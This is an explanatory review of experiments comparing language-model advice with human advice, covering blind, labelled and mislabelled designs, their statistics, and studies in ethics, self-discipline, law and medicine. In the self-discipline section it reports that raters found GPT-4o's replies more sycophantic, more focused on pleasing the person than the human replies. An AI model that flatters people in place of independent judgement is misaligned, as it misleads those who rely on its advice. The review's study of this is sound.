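# Do people prefer advice from language models when they do not know who wrote it?

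## How do researchers test whether people prefer a machine's advice?

A language model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that generates text in reply to what a user types. People ask these programs what to do about a quarrel, a rash or a pension. The replies count as advice under the definition in the review *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), which is a message whose real or apparent purpose is to guide what somebody does about a decision or problem. More than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked generative AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan (2026).

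Whether people prefer a language model's advice to a person's depends a good deal on what they know when they judge it. Some experimenters hide the author, some name the author truthfully, some name the wrong one, and some ask for a preference before showing any advice. These experiments measure different things, but their results are often reported as if they were the same finding.

### Forecasts and estimates

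Psychologists studied machine advice long before chatbots, but the advice was usually a number produced by a statistical formula. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three studies, participants read the application files of business students and forecast how well each had done. In the other two, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the forecasts of a statistical formula or those of a human (themselves in four studies, another participant in the fifth). The formula was more accurate in every study, with human errors 15–29% larger than the formula's on the student task and 90–97% larger on the airline task.

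In four of the studies, the experimenters also varied what people saw before choosing. Some watched the formula make practice forecasts and then learned the true answers, so they saw it miss. They chose the formula less often than people who had not watched it, even though most of those who saw both forecasters had seen the formula beat the human. In one of the four studies, the drop among people who had seen the formula win was small enough to be due to chance. The term "algorithm aversion", which comes from the paper's title, is used more broadly for a preference for human judgement even when the machine's is as good or better.

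The finding is narrower than the name. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that people in those studies who had seen no performance data either preferred the formula or were indifferent, and that later writers nevertheless cited the paper as proof of a general distrust. Their own experiments went the other way. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, told everyone that the advice was 163 pounds, and let them revise. Half read that the figure came from an algorithm, half that it came from other people. The measure was "weight on advice", the share of the distance between first guess and advice that a person travels:

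$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

Someone who starts at 143 pounds and moves to 152 has covered 9 of the 20 pounds between the first estimate and the advice, a weight of 0.45. The average weight was 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human label, which would take the same person only to 149. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. They found it again for forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. When they asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, the academics on average expected the opposite.

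These experiments could credit the same advice to people or to an algorithm without deceiving anyone. The 163 pounds was an average of many people's guesses, so both labels were true, because people had made the guesses and an algorithm had averaged them. Studies of chatbots lack this advantage, since a researcher has to deceive somebody to present the same letter of advice from ChatGPT under two different authors.

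The machine was also compared with weak human alternatives. When Logg and colleagues offered a choice between an algorithm and a fellow participant, 88% chose the algorithm; when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, 66% did. We can't infer much from either figure about whether people would prefer an algorithm to a doctor or a professional columnist. The algorithm's advice was a bare number, with no reasoning for participants to assess. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) argues that a language model gives its reasons in ordinary prose, so people can assess its advice before deciding whether to use it. The older results should therefore not be assumed to apply to language models.

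### Four conditions

Suppose a woman is wondering whether to tell a friend about a partner's affair. Before she reads any advice, a researcher could ask whether she would rather hear from a human expert or an AI system. This prior choice measures what she expects of each. The researcher could instead show her two letters of advice, either without naming their authors (blind, or unlabelled, evaluation) or with their true authors named (disclosure). The remaining option is mislabelling, in which the researcher names a false author, for example by telling her that a human expert wrote a letter that came from ChatGPT.

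Meincke and colleagues tested three of these conditions in one experiment, with 642 people and 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in March 2023, wrote the competing letters. Each participant saw five dilemmas. The 219 people who chose in advance picked the AI in 27.4% of cases. The AI's share was 46.8% among the 211 who read both letters with their true authors named, and 53.7% among the 212 who read them without names.

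The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% does not isolate the effect of reading the advice, because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would prefer to receive advice from, while the others said which letter was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Only the labels differed between the disclosed and unlabelled groups, so the smaller gap between those two groups is more trustworthy.

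For mislabelling the clearest design crosses the actual source with the stated source. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 patients' questions from an online forum, each with one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read a single answer and rated it from 1 to 5. Chance decided which answer a person read and, separately, which author the researchers named. The average ratings for empathy were:

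| | Readers told "chatbot" | Readers told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Changing the text under the same label (down a column) makes a difference of about one point, compared with 0.25 to 0.35 for changing the label on the same text (along a row). An experiment that used only truthful labels would have produced just two of the four cells, 3.30 and 2.58. The gap of 0.72 between them would have combined the advantage of the text with the disadvantage of the label, with no way to separate the two.

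Even the full table doesn't show how readers rate answers when they are told nothing about the author. ChatGPT's answers scored 3.65 when labelled as a physician's and 3.30 when labelled as a chatbot's. If readers with no label would have given them 3.65, the chatbot label lowers the score by 0.35 and the physician label has no effect. If they would have given 3.30, the physician label raises it by 0.35 and the chatbot label has no effect. Comparing the two labels can't distinguish these cases. The effect of disclosure is the difference between scores with a label and scores without one, so measuring it requires a third group that sees no label. A clinic would need that measurement to decide whether to tell its patients that software drafted a message.

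Attention checks are another weak point of label experiments. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept those who met requirements that included correctly naming the stated author. The final groups had 476 people who were told the author was a chatbot and 978 who were told it was a physician. If the checks caused this imbalance, rather than the way the researchers assigned people, the two groups may no longer be comparable.

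### Choices, ratings and the size of a difference

Researchers can show a rater two texts and ask which is better, or show one text and ask for a score. Comparing two texts gives a choice share, the percentage of raters who pick a given text. If 100 raters each compare a model's letter with a columnist's and 60 pick the model's, its choice share is 60%. That figure doesn't show whether the 60 raters found the model's letter much better or only slightly better.

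Researchers usually compare scores using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. If the model's letters average 5.3 on a seven-point scale, the columnist's average 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the weight-guessing experiment above, the difference between the two labels was a d of 0.42.

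An odds ratio compares choices between two conditions, and a value of 1 means no difference. Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. If people choose the model's advice 60 times out of 100 without labels, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. If they choose it 50 times out of 100 with labels, the odds are 1, so the odds ratio is 1.5. People are only 1.2 times as likely to choose the model's advice without labels, however, because 60% is 1.2 times 50%. For a single group, researchers can compare the odds with those of an even split, which are 1. A share of 57% then gives an odds ratio of 57/43, or about 1.3.

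Scoring texts separately and choosing between them can seem to give conflicting results. In a pilot study in the autumn of 2023, Meincke and colleagues showed unlabelled letters to 187 people, including clergy, ethics scholars and business students. Those who scored letters one at a time rated GPT-4's and the columnist's almost equally (d = 0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). Those who saw the two letters together chose GPT-4's 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.34, interval 1.01 to 1.79). Readers may well notice more when they see two texts together, and a forced choice counts even a slight preference as a full vote. But the results are compatible even without these effects. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.08 means that a random score for the model's letters beats a random score for the columnist's about 52% of the time. The upper limit of the interval, 0.30, corresponds to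 about 58%, so the observed 57% falls within the range.

Comparing values of d across papers also takes some care, because authors divide the difference in means by different measures of spread. In Ruben and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60, with standard deviations near 0.78. Dividing the 0.65 difference by 0.78 gives about 0.83, a large effect. The published d is 0.56, which matches dividing by the spread of the question-by-question differences. Both methods are legitimate. Averaging many raters' scores before computing d also raises it, because this removes much of the spread; the tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* calls the result "embellished data".

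### Counting raters and counting texts

Suppose 100 raters give five judgements each. That makes 500 judgements, but not 500 independent pieces of evidence, because a rater who likes long, warm letters will like them five times. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, give the correction:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

Here n is the total number of judgements, m the number from each rater, and r the correlation between judgements by the same rater. With r = 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the effective number of judgements is 500/1.8, or about 278. It would be 500 if r were 0, and 100 if r were 1, because each rater would then be repeating one opinion. Doubling the judgements to ten per rater would raise the effective number only to about 357, whereas doubling the raters to 200, with five judgements each, would raise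 it to about 556.

Even small correlations within clusters weaken a study when the clusters are large. Killip and colleagues describe a trial in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients. The correlation among patients of the same physician was only 0.017, yet the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent patients would have, and the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size fell from 80% to 61%. The formula suits studies that measure how often people choose one kind of text, or that compare separate groups of raters. When each person scores both kinds of text, a habit of giving high marks raises both scores and mostly cancels out in the comparison.

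Texts form clusters in the same way. In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, about 22 people read answers to each of the 65 questions. If judgements about the same question correlated at 0.2 (an invented figure), the 1,454 ratings would count as about 280 independent ones, and adding more raters could never raise that above 65/0.2, or 325. Ruben and colleagues allowed for this by running their main tests on about 60 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of questions, rather than the 1,400 or so they would have had if they had treated every rating as independent.

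Many researchers test only a few texts or other stimuli. The brain-imaging paper *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that hardly anyone would trust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet researchers routinely compare equally small sets of stimuli. Wells and Windschitl stress in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few stimuli can change what a study measures as well as limit how far its results generalise. For example, if the only human-written letter in an experiment is curt and the machine's is courteous, the experiment compares tone rather than human and machine writing.

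The ethics experiment shows how much the number of dilemmas can matter. Meincke and colleagues used a statistical model that allows the preference for the AI or the human to vary by person and by dilemma. It measures preference in log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), where an even split is 0. The preference varied across dilemmas with a standard deviation of about 0.62, so the average over 20 dilemmas has a standard error of 0.62/√20, or 0.14, even before accounting for variation among raters. Without labels, the AI's share was 53.7%, which is only 0.17 above an even split in that model. For new dilemmas of the same kind, the preference is therefore hard to distinguish from an even split, and recruiting ten thousand more raters would not settle it. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled groups is more reliable because both groups read the same 20 pairs of letters. However,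 all the human letters came from one columnist.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, objects to the usual remedy of using dozens or hundreds of items. Simonsohn argues that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully and report the result for each one, because an average can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Meincke and colleagues plotted their 20 dilemmas separately. In four of them, people who had read the letters favoured the AI less than people who chose before reading. Those four dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and in them the columnist gave plain instructions while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Simonsohn's argument suits a test of why a label changes opinions better than a test of the broad claim that people prefer a model's advice, because that claim extends to texts nobody has yet shown them.

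The chatbot texts used in these studies also become outdated. Ruben and colleagues published in December 2025, but their chatbot answers came from a 2023 study. The systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* appeared in July 2026 and still draws on comparisons from 2023 and 2024. Meincke and colleagues told Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's magazine, that they were curious whether their results would change if they reran the experiments now. Newer models have replaced those tested in most published comparisons, so a preference share means little without the model's name and the date. The shares may have fallen as well as risen since then, because readers have also had three more years of exposure to chatbot prose.

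## With the source hidden, how does model advice on everyday, moral and legal problems compare with human advice?

Language models used to lose this kind of test badly. In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) took 200 popular requests for advice posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks. They paired the highest-voted human reply to each request with a model's reply and hid who wrote them. Three paid online workers chose the more helpful reply in each pair, and the majority decided. The best model, a version of T5 further trained on about 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice, won 14.5% of the time. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model without that extra training, won about 4% of the time.

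T5 sometimes misread the situation. One student who panicked around dead animals wanted to get out of a school dissection, and T5 replied as if the student had asked the teacher to do a project on dead animals. The human replies also varied in quality. When Zellers and colleagues compared the second-highest-voted comment with the highest, it won 41% of the time, far more often than any model.

### Columnists, students and an ethicist

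By 2023 the result had reversed. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) drew five questions at random from each of ten newspaper advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. GPT-4 answered all 50 in June 2023, with no instruction except to respond to the question. The researchers then showed 404 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk one question each, with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's. When asked to choose between the two, people more often chose GPT-4's answer as more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and as better overall.

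ChatGPT's answers also averaged 281 words, about twice the columnists' 142. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey of 401 people, using new ChatGPT answers written to the columnists' length, and people still preferred ChatGPT's. They show the exact shares only in a graph, but the test statistics for the second survey imply that about 73% of people thought ChatGPT's answer was better and about 69% thought it was more empathetic.

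Ten columnists are a much better sample of human advisers than one, and 50 questions is a reasonable number. A weakness is that the questions go back to November 2019, so GPT-4 may have trained on some of the columnists' answers.

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared moral judgements rather than advice. The researchers described ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, and asked 68 undergraduates to explain why each was or was not wrong. Two trained raters picked the best student answers, and GPT-4 answered the same question. The researchers then showed all ten pairs of answers to 286 American adults, who compared them on ten qualities and could say they had no preference.

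For each quality, Aharoni and colleagues counted how many more times out of ten a person chose GPT-4's answer than the student's. The average lead was 3.0 for intelligence, 2.1 for agreement ("Which response do you agree with more?"), 1.5 for trustworthiness and zero for compassion. If nobody had used the "no preference" option, a lead of 2.1 would mean people sided with GPT-4 about six times in ten. The paper gives a large effect size for overall quality (r = 0.64), which reflects how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4, but the margin was modest. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style.

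Older models did less well, even against ordinary people. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family, then asked 153 other people whether they agreed with each answer. On questions with no moral stakes, people agreed more with the human answers (d = 0.58). On dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, they agreed more with the models (d = 0.49), although the difference for the older of the two models could have been due to chance. They showed no clear preference on less personal moral dilemmas. The experimenters also paid participants to guess who had written each answer, so the agreement scores may partly reflect those guesses.

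Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a stronger human adviser, the Ethicist columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas without knowing that a model had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Nuance was the only measure with no significant difference. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 501 people compared moral explanations from GPT-3.5-turbo with those of other participants and favored the model's by a small margin.

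Meincke and colleagues raise two objections to this work. Some of the dilemmas date from before GPT-4o's training ended, so its training data could have included Appiah's published replies. Lay raters may also miss subtle flaws in an ethical argument. Meincke and colleagues' own experiments with the same columnist used only dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, and participants chose the model's advice only a little over half the time when the advice was unlabelled. In the pilot, people recruited online chose it 59.6% of the time and business students 51.3%.

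### Self-discipline advice from Reddit

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of these comparisons. It uses posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum with more than two million members where people ask for help with habits and self-control. The researchers collected the top 1,000 posts from April 2022 to April 2024 that were tagged as needing advice. They removed posts about self-harm and other crises and posts without usable comments, then randomly chose 50 of the remaining 300.

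Each post came with two human replies, the highest-scoring comment and one that scored at the 90th percentile of its thread. In August 2025 the researchers added a reply from GPT-5, then OpenAI's most advanced model, and one from GPT-4o, which many users had asked the company to bring back after GPT-5 replaced it. They told both models to write like a typical Reddit commenter and to avoid bullet points.

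The raters were 161 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. All said they worked as teachers, human resources staff, career coaches, therapists, nutritionists, personal trainers or something similar. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that they "may not technically be". Their jobs involve giving advice, which is a reason to take their opinions seriously, but most have no special knowledge of how people change their habits.

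Each rater read two posts, each with four unlabelled replies. They scored every reply from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as that it was likely to be effective or that it suited the person's situation. They then ranked each post's four replies by overall effectiveness, and again by long-term benefit, imagining that the person followed the advice for several months.

Kumar and colleagues converted each reply's rank into a "probability of superiority", the share of the other three replies ranked below it. First place scores 1, second place 2/3, third place 1/3 and last place 0, so random ranking would give every source an average of 0.5. If the two models had always taken the top two places and each had come first half the time, both would have averaged 5/6, or about 0.83. The score pools comparisons with all three other replies, so it doesn't give the percentage of raters who preferred a model's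 reply to the top comment.

Raters ranked GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equally on overall effectiveness, and both clearly above the two human replies. The gap widened when raters considered long-term benefit. This is weak evidence against the idea that model replies appeal only at first glance, because raters were predicting how advice would affect someone they did not know, and nobody in the study followed any of it.

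The ratings showed the same order. Both models scored higher than the top comment for effectiveness, clarity, support, fit to the person and whether the rater would ask the same source again. The top comment scored higher than the 90th-percentile one. Raters also thought GPT-4o's replies were more focused on pleasing the person than the human replies were, which is the paper's measure of sycophancy (a tendency to agree or flatter instead of giving independent judgement). They evidently didn't mark GPT-4o down for this when ranking the replies.

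Raters scored GPT-4o slightly above GPT-5 on almost every quality, but found GPT-5 slightly less sycophantic. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model can improve on standard tests of ability without becoming a better adviser. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that both models outranked the human replies. Neither ranking showed a reliable difference between the two models. GPT-4o ranked higher for long-term benefit, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The researchers had also set GPT-5 to give short answers, so raters who prefer fuller replies would have marked it down for a setting that any user can change.

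GPT-4o's training data may include some of these Reddit threads, since it runs to October 2023 and the posts come from a period mostly before that date. Kumar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 20 posts from November 2025, which could not have been in the training data. GPT-4o's advice averaged 5.98 for likely effectiveness, against 4.73 for the top Reddit comment, and 6.33 against 4.67 for whether the rater would seek advice from the source again. Its sycophancy score was also higher, at 5.03 against 3.45. Memorised threads are therefore unlikely to explain the main result. But the only raters in this check were three of the paper's co-authors, who knew what the first study had found.

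#### Human advice with a model's edits

A second study tested whether editing could improve the replies. For 25 of the posts, the researchers had GPT-5 revise the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply, each in two ways. In one version, GPT-5 looked for gaps in the advice and filled them. In the other, it made only the changes that raters in the first study had asked for. A new group of 49 raters with the same kinds of jobs then compared the four edited replies.

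For overall effectiveness, the raters ranked the human comment with GPT-5's own edits first and the GPT-4o reply with GPT-5's own edits second. For long-term benefit, they ranked these versions third and first, respectively. The human comment with the raters' requested changes came last on both measures. Kumar and colleagues report no significance tests for these rankings, and with 49 raters, the order at the top could easily change if the study were repeated.

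It is also doubtful whether the winning advice counts as human. GPT-5 was told to make minimal edits and match the original length, but it expanded the human comments from an average of 113 words to 317, so nearly two-thirds of the words in the winning replies came from the model. One post was from an unemployed 31-year-old man with no real friends, whose one good habit was exercise. The top comment was a single sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-5 kept that sentence and added suggestions about low-cost qualifications, a free coaching session for a friend, a ten-minute walk for bad days, a weekly review and a crisis line.

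When GPT-5 made only the requested changes, the human comments stayed close to their original length, at 120 words, and ranked last. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that light editing makes a forum comment competitive. It suggests more narrowly that a model can build a well-liked reply around a person's idea, but even that is uncertain because the raters never saw edited and unedited comments side by side.

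### Legal advice

Legal questions have better and worse answers, which is often not true of questions about friendship or motivation. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared legal advice from GPT-4o with advice from three lawyers, who specialised in traffic, planning and property law respectively. The researchers wrote six cases in each area under UK law, modelled on questions from a Reddit legal forum. GPT-4o and the relevant lawyer each wrote a short answer to every case. Participants had little or no legal training. Each read all 18 cases, nine with a lawyer's answer and nine with GPT-4o's, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

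In the first experiment, 50 people saw the answers without labels, though they knew that lawyers had written some and a language model the rest. Their average confidence was 7.23 for GPT-4o's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. A second experiment repeated this with 78 new people and found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. The published effect sizes are 0.55 and 0.37. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the ratings instead gives about 0.41 and 0.24.

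Another 50 people in the first experiment saw the same answers with their true authors named. They rated GPT-4o 7.42 and the lawyers 7.30, a difference that could easily be chance. These ratings were higher than the unlabelled group's, by 0.56 for the lawyers and 0.19 for GPT-4o. The evidence that labels changed the gap between the two sources is weak (p = 0.04). Schneiders and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 1.58, meaning that the data fit an effect only 1.58 times better than no effect.

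Length can't explain GPT-4o's lead here, because the lawyers' answers were longer, averaging 170 words to GPT-4o's 124. GPT-4o's answers were harder to read by a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they did not test this.

The lawyers were also unpaid and had to fit their advice into a paragraph, which lawyers rarely do for clients. The researchers then cut passages in which the lawyers restated the facts, checking with legal experts that the meaning had not changed. Each area had only one lawyer, so a dislike of one person's style could affect a third of the comparison, and the result may not extend to other lawyers or cases.

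Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, and the two sources sometimes disagreed on the main point. One homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within the general height rules needs no planning permission, and that limits on material or colour apply only in special cases such as conservation areas. A reader who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence that the law allows.

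### Does the lead shrink against stronger advisers?

The table orders the comparisons roughly by the strength of the human adviser, from people recruited online to a professional philosopher. All the results come from readers who were not told who wrote each text.

| Human comparator | Study | Model | Raters and texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | Garcia and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5-era models | 153 raters, 60 scenarios | Humans ahead on non-moral questions, models on the most personal dilemmas |
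| Best answers from 68 undergraduates | Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | 286 raters, 10 pairs | Model ahead by about 2 choices in 10 on agreement |
| 90th-percentile and top Reddit comments | Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 161 raters, 50 posts | Both models ranked above both comments |
| Ten newspaper columns | Howe and colleagues | GPT-4 | 401 raters, 50 questions | About 73% thought the model's answer better at equal length |
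| Three specialist lawyers | Schneiders and colleagues | GPT-4o | 50 and 78 raters, 18 cases | Model ahead by 0.49 and 0.26 points out of 9 |
| Appiah | Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | 900 raters, 50 dilemmas | Model ahead on everything except nuance |
| Appiah | Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | 212 raters, 20 dilemmas | 53.7% of choices went to the model |

The model's lead does not shrink steadily down the table. GPT-4 did better against newspaper columnists than against students, and humans came out ahead in some respect in only one comparison, where the advisers were ordinary people. But the rows differ in more than the human adviser. Garcia and colleagues tested much older models than the rest, and explaining why a robbery is wrong is a different task from advising someone about a sister's wedding, so comparisons that hold more of these things constant are more informative.

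For the 20 newer posts in Kumar and colleagues, the same raters scored GPT-4o's advice 1.91 points higher in likely effectiveness than the 90th-percentile comment and 1.25 points higher than the top comment. Choosing a better human reply therefore reduced GPT-4o's lead by about a third. Both comments came from unpaid strangers, so this comparison covers only a small part of the range between a casual adviser and a professional.

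Appiah's column, The Ethicist, is one of the ten columns in Howe and colleagues. GPT-4 won about 73% of choices against the ten columns together, but only between 54% and 57% against Appiah alone in Meincke and colleagues. Appiah may be a stronger adviser than the average columnist. But Meincke and colleagues also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that style would not determine people's choices, and excluded dilemmas that the model could have trained on. Either precaution could have narrowed GPT-4's lead. Dillion and colleagues found a clearer lead over Appiah, but they used a newer model and did not exclude dilemmas it could have trained on.

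Model advice can be rated much higher than human advice when the human advisers are weak. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation in a live chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and they rated the quality of the model's advice much higher (d = 0.89). The test was not blind, because people knew which kind of adviser they had, but the human advisers wrote an average of only 65 words per conversation, compared with the model's 525. With similar human advisers for comparison, *Me vs. the machine?* found higher ratings for ChatGPT's advice when readers believed that another participant had written it.

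The results suggest that the model's lead narrows when the human adviser is better, and that it is usually small against specialists and Appiah. None of the blind comparisons with GPT-4 or a later model shows human advice clearly ahead overall. But most of the human advisers wrote a single short reply to a stranger. None of these blind tests let them ask questions first, as a solicitor normally would, or start out knowing much of the story, as a friend would.

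## With the source hidden, do raters prefer chatbots or clinicians on health questions?

The best-known comparison in medicine also used questions from Reddit. On r/AskDocs, a forum with about 474,000 members, volunteers answer health questions, including doctors whose credentials the moderators have checked. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) drew 195 questions at random from October 2022, each with a physician's reply. In December 2022, they gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about three weeks earlier and which ran on GPT-3.5.

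Five health professionals then judged the unlabelled answers, three for each question, for a total of 585 judgements. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 75.0% to 81.8%). On five-point scales, ChatGPT averaged 4.13 for quality against the physicians' 3.26, and 3.65 for empathy against 2.15. For empathy, 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers averaged 4 ("empathetic") or higher, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

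ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. A quarter of the physicians' replies had 17 words or fewer. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The physician replied in three sentences, telling the person that they would probably be fine and should flush the eye, and giving the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, said to continue for at least 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that need urgent care and added that blindness was unlikely. All three raters preferred ChatGPT's answer, which is understandable because some of the extra words were useful.

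ChatGPT's lead was smaller when the physicians wrote longer replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 71.4% of judgements when the physician's reply was longer than the physicians' median, and in 62.0% (interval 54.0% to 69.3%) when it was among the longest quarter. Physicians who write more may also take more care, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The raters were co-authors of the paper, which could have biased them, and they did not score accuracy separately. Online participants in Ruben and colleagues' label experiment, which reused some of this material, also favoured ChatGPT's answers.

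### Fifteen studies of empathy

Many researchers copied the design. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, 2025) found 15 studies up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and health professionals. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher. In the other two, both in dermatology, the clinicians did.

Howcroft and colleagues could pool figures from 13 of the 15 studies (not quite the same 13). The standardised mean difference in empathy scores, which is read like Cohen's d, was 0.87 in favour of the chatbots (95% interval 0.54 to 1.20). A chatbot's answer therefore has about a 73% chance of scoring higher than a clinician's. Howcroft and colleagues put the difference at roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

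The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and results from individual studies ranged far outside it, from −0.99 to 2.08. Chance accounts for very little of that variation (I² was 97%). The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, and the published variance between them implies a range of about −0.1 to 2.1 for the next study of the same kind. A hospital that tried GPT-4 on its own messages could therefore have found no lead or a very large one. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with an interval of −0.14 to 1.16, so GPT-3.5's lead could be due to chance.

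Some of the large effect sizes are partly due to how they were calculated. The study by Ayers and colleagues has an effect size of 1.91 in the pooled analysis. That matches dividing its 1.5-point gap by the spread of scores already averaged over three raters. Averaging narrows the spread, which inflates the effect size.

The measurements were also crude. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated scale, usually a single question such as how empathetic the response was. The other study, a comparison with neurologists, used an established ten-item questionnaire about empathy in consultations. It found the smallest chatbot lead of any study, 0.15, though it covered only four patient emails. No rater had asked the question being answered. The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public or patients standing in for the patient who had, and they judged only text. Howcroft and colleagues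 rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

"Health professional" is also a loose term here. One study used reception nurses. Another, with the largest effect (2.08), compared GPT-4 with patient relations officers replying to complaints, so it isn't evidence about doctors or medical advice. A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found an effect of 1.02, but it relies on much of the same early work, so it adds little independent support.

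### Where clinicians won or drew level

The two dermatology exceptions provide very different evidence. *Comparing the quality of ChatGPT- and physician-generated responses to patients' dermatology questions* (Reynolds et al., 2024) used 31 patient messages from an online portal and the replies from the patients' own dermatologists. Ten blinded reviewers, seven of them physicians, strongly preferred the dermatologists' replies to GPT-3.5's and found them more readable and more empathetic. According to Howcroft and colleagues, the empathy gap was reliable among the physicians but not among the other reviewers, of whom there were only three.

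The second study barely tests the question. In *Conversational AI in health* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 18 people with skin complaints chatted with what they all believed was an AI system. A dermatologist typed the messages to ten of them. The other eight got messages written by Med-PaLM 2, a Google model tuned for medicine, and corrected by a dermatologist where necessary. The researchers counted phrases of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in the transcripts, but had nobody rate empathy. The dermatologists expressed appreciation more often, but they also sent more messages, which would raise the count by itself. Participants' worry about their skin fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them, and Li and colleagues say they did not set out to compare how well the two worked.

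#### Questions from other doctors

Raters preferred clinicians' answers most strongly when the questions also came from clinicians. Hannover Medical School runs a service that advises doctors about medicines, such as whether two drugs are safe together for a particular patient. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 consecutive queries from 2023 and gave them to GPT-3.5 in the original German. Three doctors, with one, four and 23 years of experience, compared its answers with the service's. They preferred the service's answer in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases. All three gave the service a median quality score of 5 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 a median of 2.

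ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The most experienced rater found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers and 12 of the service's. The gap in language quality was much smaller, and one rater saw no difference.

The blinding failed, because the raters, who were also co-authors, recognised ChatGPT's answers as AI-written in 209 of 210 cases. A low opinion of chatbots could therefore have affected their scores. They also often disagreed about which answers contained errors. But prejudice is unlikely to explain such a strong preference, given mistakes like the one about insulin.

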